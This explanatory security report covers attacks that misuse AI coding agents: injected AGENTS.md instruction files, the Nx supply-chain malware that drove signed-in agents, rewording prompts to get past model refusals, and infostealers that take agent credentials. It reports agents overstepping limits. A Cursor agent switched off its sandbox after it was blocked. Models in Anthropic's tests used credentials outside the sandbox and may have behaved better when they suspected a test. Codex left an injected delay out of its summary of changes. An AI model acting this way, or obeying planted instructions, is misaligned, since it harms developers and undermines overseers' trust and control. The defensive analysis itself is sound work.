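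The marketplace removed all 83 malicious skills after the researchers reported them, but copies are harder to remove. The researchers traced one malicious payload to 330 files in 70 repositories, under 15 different skill names.

### Instructions that lead an agent to run code

With prompt injection, the agent itself starts the hostile code, using the same tools it uses for the developer's work. The developer's only decision is whether to approve the action when prompted.

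In October 2026, Forever Security reported that a coding agent on a customer's computer had tried to install a malicious npm package called function-color. Forever's software blocked the installation. The instruction to install the package came from a file named `AGENTS.md` in the user's Downloads folder. Developers use files with that name to give agents instructions about a project, and this one was aimed at Codex.

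The file was 13 KB long and looked like dull engineering guidelines. The researchers say the length helped, because Codex refuses a short request to install the package. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), the attack went as follows when they repeated it:

1. The user opened Codex in the Downloads folder and gave it any task.
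2. Codex followed the file before starting on the task. It does so only in folders it trusts, and Downloads counts once the user has worked there.
3. Codex added the attacker's MCP server to its own settings, then installed the package.

This worked in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless program in place of the malware, which the researchers ran only once, in an isolated virtual machine. A single injected instruction made Codex change settings that apply to the whole computer, so later sessions in any project also started the attacker's server, an add-on the user never chose.

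Nobody knows how the file got onto the customer's machine. Forever showed that a website can save such a file to the Downloads folder without a click, and operating systems don't ask for confirmation with text files as they do with downloaded programs. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that half of Forever's customers run an agent in that folder at least sometimes. Those customers pay a company to watch their agents, so they may use agents more than most developers do.

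Claude Code was harder to fool, so the researchers wrote a different file for it. That file led Claude Code to send its requests, including the login token, through their server in about half of their tests. The two rates come from different attacks, so they can't be used to rank the products. Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) lists Forever's advice, which includes checking new repositories for instruction files and not starting agents in Downloads.

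Malicious packages can plant these files too. TrapDoor's npm payload wrote instruction files for Claude Code and Cursor, with the orders in zero-width characters, which are invisible to a person reading the file. *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a software library, built by NVIDIA's security testers, that wrote an `AGENTS.md` when it detected Codex. Codex then inserted a five-minute delay into the developer's program and did not mention the delay in its summary of the changes. OpenAI answered that this adds little to the risk of a compromised library, which can already run code. That is fair as far as permissions go, but deleting the library does not delete the instruction file, so a developer cleaning up after an attack has to look for both.

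An attacker can also put instructions in text that an agent reads only for information. Researchers at the AI Now Institute hid them in the documentation and source code of a copy of geopy, a Python library. When asked to review the library for security problems, Claude Code and Codex ran the researchers' program instead. Cyber Security News' *Cyber AI Agents Like Claude Code, GPT-5.5 Can Be Hijacked* (2026) reports that this worked in the agents' automatic approval modes, without any special settings. Hyrax (2026) describes an attack by Tenet Security that used a fake error report in the monitoring service Sentry, which agents read through an MCP server. The reported success rate against Claude Code, Cursor and Codex was 85%.

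Approval prompts would interrupt many of these attacks, but some agent modes skip them. Backslash Security points out that Codex's `exec` mode, made for unattended pipelines, runs commands without approval prompts. Prompts can also mislead users. In an attack that Hyrax attributes to Adversa AI, the user approved what looked like an ordinary file copy, but a disguised link in the repository made it overwrite the agent's MCP settings.

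In Forever's test of Cursor, a web page displayed a harmless button with a command for the agent hidden behind it, and the user approved the command with a single key press. Help Net Security reports that when Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, though the page contained no instruction to do so. Cursor patched the flaw on 1 October 2026.

### Agents that use a credential nobody gave them

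An agent can also misuse access without an attacker. Suppose a developer asks an agent to deploy a test version, but the agent's own token lacks permission. A nearby configuration file contains a stronger token for the live system, which the agent can read because it runs as the developer. The developer agreed to the task but never decided whether the agent could use that token, and an approval prompt that shows only the deployment command may not reveal which credential the command uses.

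Anthropic tested for behaviour of this kind before it released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. It ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox that it had deliberately weakened, and most of the tasks were impossible without escaping. It counted the scenarios in which the model used credentials or files placed outside the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the results:

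| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The count includes files as well as credentials, so the share that involved a credential may be smaller. The 3.1% figure also isn't an estimate for everyday work, where few tasks require an escape and few sandboxes have deliberate holes. The comparison between models is more useful, and the drop from 39% is large. But Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than earlier Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Some of the improvement could come from the model behaving better when it suspects a test.

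Anthropic disclosed that an external tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

An agent can also come across working credentials without searching for them. Check Point examined about 46,500 published software packages and found that 428 contained a Claude Code settings file included by accident. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla* reports that about one in 13 of those files held a live npm, GitHub or Hugging Face credential. An agent that used one would be acting in a stranger's account.

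## What happened when malware used tools that were already signed in?

The best-documented case began on 26 August 2025, when an attacker published malicious versions of Nx, a build system for JavaScript projects with several million downloads a week. As in many earlier attacks, the code ran through an install script. It then started the developers' AI tools, which were already signed in, and used them to search for files worth stealing. It also got each developer's GitHub token from the GitHub CLI and used it to publish everything it had collected. The attack is known as "s1ngularity", after the names of the repositories it created.

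### How the attacker came to publish as Nx

Nx's repository had an automated job that checked the titles of pull requests, which are changes that outsiders propose to a project. Strumpflohner, in *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's own account, explains how the attacker got from there to the npm registry:

1. The job pasted each title into a shell command without cleaning it. The attacker opened a pull request whose title contained commands, and the job ran them.
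2. The job had the permissions of Nx's repository, including a token that could change its contents. The project still used an old GitHub default that gave every job this much access.
3. The attacker used this token to create a branch with an altered script and to start Nx's publishing job on that branch.
4. The publishing job held Nx's npm token, and the altered script sent it to the attacker.

This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy, because the job acted on a stranger's text with the project's authority. The Nx team had learned of the flaw but thought it could not expose any secrets, because the title-checking job had none. Kurmi's *s1ngularity* (2025), an analysis by the security company StepSecurity, reports that the team removed the job from the main branch almost immediately, but it remained in older branches, where an attacker could still trigger it. Snyk's *Weaponizing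 AI Coding Agents for Malware* (2025) estimates that Claude Code wrote the flawed job, which entered the project five days before the attack.

The malicious packages had no provenance, a signed record of the build that produced a package. The Nx team could tell from this that the packages had not come from its pipeline, but npm installs packages whether or not they have provenance.

McCarty (2025), in *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, counts 19 malicious versions of eight packages, which the attacker published in about two hours. Strumpflohner says they were available for four hours, and Kurmi says five hours and 20 minutes. The figures differ mostly because they use different endpoints. npm removed the affected versions of the main package after about four hours, and Nx revoked the compromised account's access about an hour later. According to Kurmi's timeline, npm didn't remove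 some other packages until the next morning, nearly 12 hours after the first malicious package appeared.

Some victims got the malware without choosing to install Nx that night. Certain versions of Nx Console, the project's editor extension, checked for updates by fetching the latest Nx package and running it, so opening VS Code could run the malware.

### What the install script did

Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025), in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, took the script apart for the security company Socket. On macOS and Linux it worked roughly as follows, and on Windows it exited at once:

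1. It copied all the environment variables.
2. It looked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q's command-line tool. It started each one it found with approval prompts switched off and asked it to search the disk and write a list of interesting files.
3. It ran the GitHub CLI's command for printing its token and read the file where npm keeps its login.
4. It added a command to the shell's startup files that tries to shut down the computer whenever the developer opens a terminal.
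5. It read every file on the agents' list.
6. It created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and uploaded everything there as one encoded file.

The agents only found and listed the files. The script read and sent them, so the agents' instructions did not include the steps that made this a theft.

Kurmi includes SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets among the malware's targets. The script didn't search for either itself, so it could get them only if an agent put them on the list. It could get the GitHub token, the npm login and the environment variables without the agents.

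### The GitHub CLI as the way out

The script collected secrets whether or not the victim had a signed-in GitHub CLI, but it needed one to upload them. The attacker had another way to receive data, having used the free service webhook.site to collect Nx's npm token. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* suggests that GitHub was the better choice for a large number of victims, because webhook.site limits anonymous users to 100 records and GitHub required no server that investigators could trace.

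This choice also made the stolen data public. The attacker had encoded the file but not encrypted it, so anyone who found a repository could decode it. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025), the company's first report, states that GitHub disabled the repositories on the morning of 27 August, after about eight hours. Wiz estimates that secrets from more than 1,700 users had leaked by then.

The misuse of the GitHub CLI combined both kinds of attack. On the victim's machine, the script used the signed-in tool to print the token, then used the token and included a copy in the upload. On 28 August, someone began using the copied tokens from elsewhere, connecting through Tor, a network that hides a user's address. They renamed victims' private repositories and made them public.

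Wiz counted more than 6,700 exposed repositories from at least 480 accounts, two-thirds of them belonging to organizations. GitGuardian (2025), which searches for leaked secrets, counted 10,767 repositories and found 82,901 secrets in them, of which 11,168 were valid. This second wave exposed far more than the first and needed only the GitHub tokens, most of which still worked a day after GitHub hid the first repositories. The attack later led to a cloud takeover by a group known as UNC6426.

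### How far the AI step got

Wiz collected leaked data from more than 1,000 victims and measured where the search by AI agents failed.

| Stage | Wiz's figure | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Victim had an AI command-line tool | About 50% | All victims, judging by Wiz's sample |
| Model refused | Almost 25% | Claude interactions |
| Workspace limits stopped the search | Almost 25% | Gemini interactions |
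| Files left the machine by this route | Under 25% | "Cases", which Wiz doesn't define |
| Files contained working secrets | Under 100 distinct secrets | More than 20,000 files |

These percentages can't be multiplied together, because the figures for refusals and workspace limits are shares of one tool's runs. Gemini refused less often than Claude, and Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, behaved much like Claude.

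The "cases" in the fourth row are probably all the victims in the sample, whether or not they had an AI tool. Wiz found leaked files in 250 cases belonging to 225 users, a little under a quarter of a sample of just over 1,000. Those 225 users would be closer to 45% of the half that had an AI tool. If the cases do include all victims, the agents produced files for the attacker on perhaps two in five of the machines that had an agent.

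Many of those files were worthless. Often the agent searched only the Nx package's own folder and listed the same 14 or 15 harmless files. Other runs failed because the victim's account had run out of credit, the login was broken, or an MCP server was misconfigured. Claude Code also requires approval to enter the mode that skips approval prompts, and on some machines this stopped it.

The working secrets that the agents found were mostly for AI services and cloud platforms. Wiz had seen no successful theft of cryptocurrency data, although wallets were the main target of the malware's first version. The attack as a whole leaked more than 2,000 verified secrets, so the agents contributed less than 5% and ordinary code supplied the rest. GitGuardian found 2,349 distinct secrets but could confirm only about half as valid, and the agents' share of the confirmed secrets could be as high as 9%.

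GitGuardian's figures for the AI step are lower than Wiz's. It found an AI tool on 33% of compromised systems. The malware tried to use one on 366 systems and produced the list of files on only 95. This is difficult to reconcile with Wiz's count of 225 users, because the script could send only the files on such a list. GitGuardian published its count two days after the attack and doesn't explain how it determined that a list existed. Both companies found that most attempts failed.

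### Refusals as a barrier

Some of the agents in GitGuardian's data explicitly refused because the request looked like credential harvesting. The attacker apparently noticed and revised the request. McCarty, head of research at the security company Safety, found at least four versions of it in the packages and ran each one several times on a Mac with approval prompts turned off. The rates below show how often each agent produced a list.

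| First published (UTC) | What the agent was to list | Gemini CLI | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 Aug., 22:31 | Files related to wallets and keys | 100% | 0% |
| 26 Aug., 23:54 | Text files in general, presented as authorized security testing | 50% | 100% |
| 27 Aug., 00:17 | Configuration files, presented as an ordinary file search | 0% | 20% |
| 27 Aug., 00:37 | Configuration files, leaving out source code | 50% | 50% |

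The success rates are rough. McCarty ran the third version ten times with Claude, but the last Gemini figure comes from two successes in five runs. Listing a file also doesn't mean it was stolen. Claude's longest list had 181,071 entries, but it included readme and licence files from across the system.

Even so, Claude's refusal in these tests depended on how the request described the files. It never agreed to look for wallets, but it listed the whole system's text files when told that the search was authorized. Wiz found the opposite effect among real victims, where mentioning security testing led to refusals. Both findings may be right, because the victims had different versions and settings from McCarty's test machine.

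The later versions seem to have failed mainly because McCarty started the agents in an empty folder, and they often searched only that folder or could not write outside it. McCarty concludes that the attacker was testing on live victims, since a few trial runs would have revealed the problem.

Model refusals are an unreliable defense against this kind of attack because the model receives only a small part of it. Developers often ask an agent to find configuration files, and the request is malicious only because of what the script does next. In *Living Off the LLM*, Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory demonstrated malware that used Gemma 3, a small open model already installed on the victim's computer. The model refused an openly malicious request but complied with a reworded one. It also wrote the parts of the malware when the script requested them as small,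 separate tasks.

Oesch and colleagues still count a model's refusals as a defence. An attacker who uses the victim's own model can't choose which one it is, and a prompt that works on one model may fail on another. The researchers advise companies to treat refusals as a security feature and to be wary of "uncensored" models, whose makers have removed the refusals. They expect this protection to weaken as attackers collect prompts that work.

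The agents in the Nx attack depended on remote services, which was another weakness for the attacker. The company that runs the model can revoke a login, and defenders can watch the traffic. *Living off the Local Model* (2026) points out that small models built into browsers and operating systems remove both obstacles. Chrome, for example, now downloads one to desktop computers. Such a model needs no cached credential, so there would be no login to revoke.

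### Did later malware do better?

The most similar later attack appeared in February 2026, in an editor extension for Trivy, a widely used security scanner. According to *MAL-2026-2230* (2026), an entry in OSV's public database of vulnerabilities and malicious packages, versions 1.8.12 and 1.8.13 on the OpenVSX extension marketplace ran AI tools with instructions to gather sensitive information and publish it through GitHub.

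grith's *AI Agent Backdoors Trivy Security Scanner, Weaponizes a VS Code Extension* gives more detail. When a developer opened a project, the extension silently started Claude Code, Codex, Gemini, Copilot and Amazon's agent Kiro, with options chosen to switch off their approval prompts. The first version posed as a forensic investigation and told the agents to send what they found through any channel they could reach, including email and Slack. The second told them to write a report and use the victim's signed-in GitHub CLI to push it to a new repository.

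The Nx script needed only a list from the agents, but the Trivy extension needed them to find the secrets, judge them and send them out. The extension seems to have achieved less than the Nx script. grith, which is developing a security product for coding agents, found no evidence that either version of the extension got data out. Stéphane Robert's blog reports that the extension was available for about 34 hours and that no public repository with the expected name exists. The missing repository is fairly good evidence that the second version failed, but the first could still have sent something by email or Slack.

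Other malware has since used coding agents in ways that ask less of the model's judgement:

- A worm described by SC Media adds a hostile MCP server to the settings of Claude Code, Cursor and other assistants. The descriptions of the server's tools contain hidden instructions to collect keys and credential files. The worm doesn't have to start an agent or switch off its prompts, because it waits for the developer to use one.
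- Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through npm, PyPI and other registries, writes a command into the settings of each agent it finds. Tenable reports that the malware then runs whenever the developer starts a session. The model takes no part in this and so has no chance to refuse.
- A toolkit analysed in *How TeamPCP's Python Toolkit Survives a C2 Takedown* turns to the victim's own GitHub account to publish stolen data if the attackers' servers are unreachable.

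None of these reports measures how much the malware obtained through the agents, so there is no later equivalent of Wiz's figures.

The Nx figures support the view that using an AI agent to search was new but added little. The install script already had the developer's file permissions, so the agents gave it no additional access. A few lines of ordinary code could have searched for the same files on every victim's machine, including the half that had no AI tool, with no risk of a model refusing. Wiz thinks the agents gave the attacker some flexibility and may have helped the malware evade detection, since a request in plain English looks less like malware than a list of wallet files does. But Wiz also thinks they made the search less consistent.

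The attack can also be seen as an early version of something more effective. The attacker wrote four requests in about two hours and apparently tested none of them. A better-prepared attacker could have had much more success, since Gemini complied with the first request every time and Claude with the second. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025) summarizes another of McCarty's arguments, that agents are unpredictable but "reliable enough at scale". Google's researchers took a similar view of a credential stealer they call QuietVault, whose description closely matches the Nx malware. SecurityWeek reports that they described such malware as "still nascent" but expected more of it.

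In the Nx attack, this route yielded fewer than 100 working secrets from more than 1,000 victims. Better requests could raise the number, but a script can search a disk without an agent's help. An agent would add more where the task needs judgement, such as working out which of a company's services a token opens, or where it has access that the script lacks, such as a connection to the company's internal documents. The Trivy extension's second version moved in this direction by asking about MCP servers and active logins. The parts of the Nx attack that have lasted so far are the simpler ones, especially the use of the victim's GitHub account.

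### Why protecting the stored credential didn't help

The Nx script got the GitHub CLI's token by requesting it from the CLI, so it didn't have to break into the credential store where the CLI normally keeps the token.

With the AI tools, the script didn't need to read a credential. Claude Code read its own login and sent an ordinary request, so Anthropic had no reason to doubt that it came from the customer. The attack would have worked even if the token had been bound to the device.

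Other factors limited the attack. Some machines had no signed-in GitHub CLI, so the malware sent no data from them in the first wave. On others, a missing confirmation or a login that no longer worked stopped the agent from starting, or the agent stayed within its own folder. Snyk recommends turning off npm's install scripts, which would have stopped this script before it reached any tool. StepSecurity offers a check that rejects pull requests containing package versions less than two days old. It would have kept the malicious Nx versions out of projects that used it, because they were all removed within half a day. It would not have helped Nx Console users, whose editor fetched the newest version automatically.

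## How are agents' own credentials stolen, and what are they used for?

The Nx malware used its victims' coding agents, but its script did not copy the agents' own logins. Other malware did so in 2026. A stolen login can be sold because model usage costs money, and it may also give the thief access to the developer's conversations, code and connected services.

Some attackers tampered with software that developers already used, so a developer can get malware just by installing or updating a familiar tool from the usual place. In April 2026, attackers compromised the command-line package of Bitwarden, a password manager. In May, attackers compromised Nx Console, the editor extension that in 2025 had only fetched the malicious Nx packages. In late October, a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension appeared in Cursor's marketplace.

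Other attackers wrote a useful tool and later added code to steal credentials. Others relied on infostealers, programs that collect saved passwords, browser sessions and other valuable files from any computer they infect.

### A Codex add-on that copied its users' logins

The npm package codexui-android gave Codex a web interface that developers could use remotely. It was a working tool under active development. It had about 27,000 downloads a week according to Hackread's *27,000-Download Codex UI Tool Secretly Stole OpenAI Refresh Tokens* (2026), or 29,000 according to The Next Web's *A popular OpenAI Codex tool with 29,000 weekly downloads*. The security company Aikido discovered that it was stealing logins and shared its findings on 27 May 2026. The theft worked as follows:

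1. The publisher kept the package harmless for about its first month on npm, probably to win users' trust, as The Hacker News (2026) reports.
2. The publisher then added code to the npm version that never appeared in the project's GitHub repository.
3. Whenever the tool started, this code read Codex's `auth.json` file and took the access token, refresh token, ID token and account ID.
4. It scrambled them and sent them to a server whose address began with "sentry", so the traffic looked like error reports to Sentry.

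The theft went on for about a month. Aikido could show that it was deliberate because the package still contained source maps, which link the published code to the original. According to a comment in the original code, the tokens should go to the publisher's server "always, independent of Sentry", so an error reporter that collected too much would not explain the theft.

Reading the source code on GitHub would not have revealed the theft. Blocking npm's install scripts would not have stopped it either, because the code responsible ran when the program loaded (Vaughan, 2026, *The codexui-android Supply Chain Attack*). But a developer who had set Codex to keep its login in the operating system's credential store would have had no `auth.json` for this code to read.

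The package also reached phones. VPNCentral's *Legitimate-Looking Codex Remote UI Stole OpenAI Codex Authentication Tokens* reports that an Android app on Google Play ran Codex in a built-in Linux environment and installed the npm package there. A second app, named Codex, reportedly did the same. The security company Corgea warns that when an app fetches the latest version of a package each time it runs, the user can get malicious code without updating the app.

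### Does a stolen Codex refresh token last forever?

Charlie Eriksen, the Aikido researcher who analysed the package, wrote that the "refresh_token doesn't expire" and that a thief could impersonate the victim indefinitely. Several news sites repeated this.

OpenAI's documentation doesn't support the first claim, because it describes tokens that Codex renews before they expire. Codex's published source code also has separate error messages for refresh tokens that have expired, already been used or been revoked by OpenAI. Each message tells the user to sign in again.

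The message about a used token points to rotation, in which the server issues a new refresh token at each renewal and cancels the old one. If someone later tries to use the cancelled token, two parties must have copies of the same login. The server can't tell which of them is the thief, so the IETF advises cancelling the newest token as well. This shuts the thief out and forces the owner to sign in again.

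What this means for a thief with a copied Codex token depends on who renews first:

- If the owner renews first, the thief's copy is useless for renewal.
- If the thief renews first, the owner's next renewal fails. Codex renews after about eight days, so the thief may have a week before this happens. Whether the thief then loses access depends on whether OpenAI cancels the newest token too or only rejects the old one.
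- If the owner has stopped using Codex, nobody else tries to renew, and the thief can continue until the login expires or someone revokes it.

A thief may not need the refresh token at first, because if Codex can go eight days between renewals, the access token presumably works for about that long. Vaughan, however, calls the access token short-lived.

Token rotation gave users of codexui-android little protection while the package was installed. The package copied the login at every start, so the thief received each new token soon after Codex did. Eriksen was right that the theft could give someone long-term access, but wrong that the token never expires. VPNCentral says, more carefully, that continued access depends on the state of the account and on revocation.

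### Infostealers add coding agents to their targets

Criminals rent infostealer malware, some of it for only a few hundred dollars a month. They infect as many machines as they can and use or sell the resulting "logs", which are bundles of everything taken from each machine. Three families, Lumma C2, RedLine and Vidar, accounted for 85.7% of the incidents in Wiz's data, according to IntelFusions' *AWS keys top the secrets infostealers steal, Wiz finds* (2026).

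A general-purpose infostealer can steal access to an AI account because browsers store session cookies for ChatGPT and Claude with all their other cookies. Okta describes an infected Windows computer in Israel whose user had downloaded a tampered copy of the game *Hearts of Iron IV*. The malware's log of stolen data included OpenAI and ChatGPT session data from one of the user's Chrome profiles. In August 2026, PYMNTS's *Hackers Target Claude Accounts With Malware That Steals Login Sessions* reported that criminals were using six existing malware families, five on Windows and one on macOS, to collect logged-in Claude sessions.

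Some malware is also written specifically to steal credentials from coding tools. *Fake Claude Code, Real Malware* (Vincent and Rousseau, 2026) describes a campaign from May in which more than 30 web pages, across 88 domains, impersonated Claude Code, the JetBrains editors and Google's NotebookLM. The malware took API keys from the coding assistants Cline and Continue.

By August, malware with such a feature was sold by subscription. Expert Insights' *Kynx Infostealer Ships With Dedicated Module for Stealing Data* (2026) reports that Kynx has a module called DevGrabber that copies stored data from eight developer tools, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The security company Gen Digital links a macOS infostealer named Djinn to data collection from Claude, Codex, Gemini, Cline and two other agents.

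Bee Stealer, which BlackFog (2026) analysed in September, collects Codex and Claude data and uses AI to write a short profile of each victim from the stolen log. An operator with thousands of records to sort can use these profiles to find valuable employees before their sessions expire. BlackFog found no evidence that the AI reads the other files the malware collects.

Symantec's report on Aoki, published on 15 October, gives the most detail on the files sought. Early versions of this infostealer, which appeared in 2026, took browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and password managers' data, and ignored AI tools. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (2026), the newest version took:

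- Claude Code's `.claude.json` file and the Claude desktop app's cookies
- ChatGPT's cookies and Codex's `config.toml` and `.env` files
- tokens for GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Gemini, JetBrains AI Assistant and Kiro
- credentials for Amazon's cloud

This list omits the files that hold the main logins for Codex (`auth.json`) and for Claude Code on Linux and Windows (`.credentials.json`). If the list is complete, Aoki misses these logins but gets the API keys and MCP credentials that users have put in settings files, along with the ChatGPT and Claude desktop sessions. Adding the two file names would be easy, and Symantec considers the malware still in development.

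### Are Aoki and Aokigahara the same malware?

Eight days after Symantec's report, Check Point announced a new infostealer that it called Aokigahara. Clubic's *Alerte, un nouvel infostealer s’intéresse grandement à vos comptes et sessions Claude* describes a module named "aisessions" that looks for authentication files, tokens and settings from Claude, ChatGPT's desktop app, Codex, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI, Cursor and Windsurf. A separate module takes Git, SSH and cloud credentials.

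The two are very probably the same malware. 一色 (2026) explains in *AIコーディングのAPIキーが狙われている* that Symantec took the name Aoki from the string "Aokigahara", which the malware uses when it decrypts its data. The two companies also described largely the same AI tools as targets within the same month. Only Check Point lists Windsurf and only Symantec lists Kiro, but that could reflect different versions of the malware. Malware authors copy each other's code, so the shared string isn't proof, and settling the matter would require comparing the two companies' samples. Until someone publishes that comparison, defenders shouldn't count the two reports as evidence of two separate campaigns.

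### What a thief can do with each kind of loot

Reports on these thefts often put what happened next to what could happen. The table separates them.

| What the attacker has | What it makes possible | What researchers or victims have reported |
|---|---|---|
| API key, or cloud credential that can pay for models | Running up usage or reselling access | Large fraudulent charges at some companies; unexplained charges on individual keys |
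| ChatGPT or Claude session | Reading conversations and uploaded files; using the subscription | Sessions in infostealer logs |
| Coding agent's login or settings | Using the agent as the victim; reaching connected services | Theft of the logins and settings |
| Control of the victim's computer | Giving commands to a signed-in agent | Two intrusions that Elastic documented |
| Claude subscription login while a Remote Control session is open | Directing the agent on the victim's computer | An attack that Netwrix described as possible |

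### Running up and reselling usage

Researchers call the theft of model usage "LLMjacking". The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports that attackers hijacked companies' AI resources and ran up fraudulent cloud charges of up to $1 million at some organizations. These losses were on business accounts that pay by usage, so they don't show what a thief can get from one developer's Claude Code or Codex login.

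A thief who wants to use AI models may not need an agent's login, because the big cloud providers also sell access to models. In Wiz's data on stolen secrets, 46% were Amazon credentials, 13% were Google Cloud credentials, and about 5% were for AI platforms, mostly OpenAI API keys.

How much a victim loses depends on how they pay. 一色, who edits a Japanese site about AI development, points out that a subscription stops when it reaches its usage limit, unless the user has allowed extra charges. The victim then can't use the tool for a while. Prepaid API credit is riskier if the account buys more automatically when the balance runs low, because the thief can keep triggering purchases until the owner notices.

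One example comes from the same week as the Aoki report, though the keys came from a server and not from developers' machines. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, has an optional service called Console that stores users' API keys for other companies' models and forwards their requests. On 17 October, its operators announced that someone had broken into an old system they were shutting down and might have taken keys belonging to 1.4% of Console's users. Some users reported charges they couldn't explain, in one case hundreds of dollars. One had used the affected key only for OpenCode, so the leak is a likely explanation.

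OpenCode's operators linked the break-in to a large "distillation attack". Distillation means training one model on another model's output. Doing this at scale without permission from the other model's owner takes a great many requests, which attackers could send with stolen keys at someone else's expense and under many different customers' names. 一色 cautions that this link doesn't establish what any particular key was used for, or that the charges users reported came from distillation.

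Resale is harder to document. Symantec compares an AI key to a stolen payment card, which a thief can sell or spend. Okta shows tools that criminals use to search huge collections of logs for accounts with particular services, including AI services. These tools suggest demand for the accounts, but Check Point could not confirm that anyone had resold or reused the credentials that Aokigahara took.

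### Reading conversations and reaching code

A thief who loads a stolen ChatGPT or Claude session into a browser may see the owner's past conversations and uploaded documents, which for a developer can include company code. Clubic notes that sensitive conversations could be used for blackmail, but Check Point had seen no extortion attempts.

Some of this material is already stored on the machine. The targets Symantec lists include Cursor's local database, which 一色 says may contain code fragments and chat text. Corgea advises victims of codexui-android to replace any secret they pasted into a Codex session, because a thief with the login might be able to read it there.

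Symantec also warns that a stolen token can expose the repositories, cloud services and build pipelines connected to the account, though this is true only of some tokens. A GitHub token with repository access gives its holder access to the owner's repositories, but an OpenAI API key does not. 一色 notes that one leaked AI key does not automatically let an attacker into the whole development environment.

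The same infection also takes other credentials, which endanger a company's code more directly. Around half of infostealer families now collect GitHub credentials, according to IntelFusions' account of Wiz's research. Aokigahara takes Git, SSH and cloud credentials as well as AI sessions, although Check Point found no proof that its operators used the two together in one attack.

### Acting through the victim's own agent

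Elastic, another security company, documented attackers using AI applications on computers they had already broken into. Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* (2026) describes two cases. On a Windows computer, an intruder with remote access used Claude Code, through its VS Code extension, to prepare tools and contact an outside server over a hidden connection. On a Mac, commands run through the ChatGPT desktop app read an internal document about the company's infrastructure and then opened the user's password store.

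Both intruders used the AI tool's login in place, so they didn't need to copy it. Elastic's findings don't point to a vulnerability in either application. The intruders could already run commands, but working through an AI tool probably made those commands look more ordinary, since developers' agents run commands all day. Mike Nichols of Elastic said that an attacker's activity through an agent "looks exactly like the employee who installed it".

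In the Remote Control attack that Netwrix described, by contrast, the thief would start with a copied login and no access to the computer. A thief who buys a login weeks later may find that it has expired or that the victim has no session open. But in 27 confirmed infostealer cases, Elastic found that attackers logged in with stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after infection, when many of the victims could still have been at their desks. That average covers all kinds of credentials, so it is evidence that thieves can act quickly enough, but not that they have taken over an agent this way.

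### What the large numbers count

The biggest figures on stolen AI credentials count exposed records and accounts, not misuse. SOCRadar's *The AI Agent Credential Crisis* (2026) found more than 3.1 million records tied to OpenAI in infostealer logs from 2025. It reports more than 3 million exposed accounts across all the AI and developer platforms it studied. The same account may appear in several records, and a record might be a ChatGPT password that the owner has since changed.

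Gen Digital's antivirus software detected infostealers on the machines of more than 3.3 million users in the first half of 2026. That figure includes infostealers that take no AI data, and the software may have stopped many of them before they sent anything.

The download counts for codexui-android are equally hard to interpret, because one developer can download a package many times, and so can build servers and npm registry mirrors, which never sign in to Codex. The month of theft could have yielded anywhere from a few hundred logins to many thousands.

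Misuse is also hard for victims to notice, especially if they have a generous usage limit, because the thief's requests are made under their name. OpenAI is better placed to count cases, since anyone using a stolen Codex login had to send it to OpenAI's servers. It could check accounts with requests from unfamiliar addresses, or with two parties trying to renew the same token.

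## How much do narrower, shorter-lived and device-bound credentials limit the damage?

What a thief gains from a copied credential depends on what it permits, how long it works and whether it works on another computer. Providers and developers can restrict all three.

### Scope: which repositories, which account, which service

GitHub offers two kinds of personal access token, which developers use in place of a password. A classic token reaches every repository its owner can, including their employer's. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a fine-grained token reaches only the repositories of a single user or organization. Its creator can limit it further to named repositories and to particular permissions, such as reading code without changing it. An organization can also require an administrator to approve each fine-grained token.

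GitHub recommends fine-grained tokens over classic ones, but for command-line work it suggests signing in to the GitHub CLI instead of creating a token. Signing in spares developers from handling a token by hand, but the token they get is broad, because the CLI needs at least read and write access to their repositories. The Nx malware stole the CLI's token.

An agent can also have its own account. On GitHub, a company can register a GitHub App, which has an identity separate from any employee's. According to GitHub, the app requests a token that expires after one hour and can limit it to certain permissions and up to 500 repositories. Without these limits, the token gets all the access the app has. The app proves its identity with a private key, and anyone who copies that key can keep requesting tokens, so the key belongs on a server that the agent cannot read.

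If the agent has its own account, an administrator can cut it off without locking out the developer, and the logs show which of them acted. But that account can have too much access. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes a company-wide assistant that reads code with its own credentials. An employee who can't open a repository can ask the assistant to fetch its contents. Goel recommends a token that lets the assistant act on behalf of the person asking, with no more access than that person has.

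A login server can also issue a token that works at only one service. Under RFC 8707, a 2020 extension to OAuth, the tool names the service when it requests the token, and the login server ties the token to that name. Other services that check the name will reject the token. This matters for MCP because an agent may connect to servers run by many companies. Without the check, a dishonest server could take the token an agent sent it and use it at another service that trusts the same login server. The June 2025 version of the MCP specification requires agents to name the server they want a token for. Restricting each token to one service does not protect against malware that copies the agent's whole credentials file, since the thief then has a valid token for each service.

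### Lifetime: helper scripts and workload identity federation

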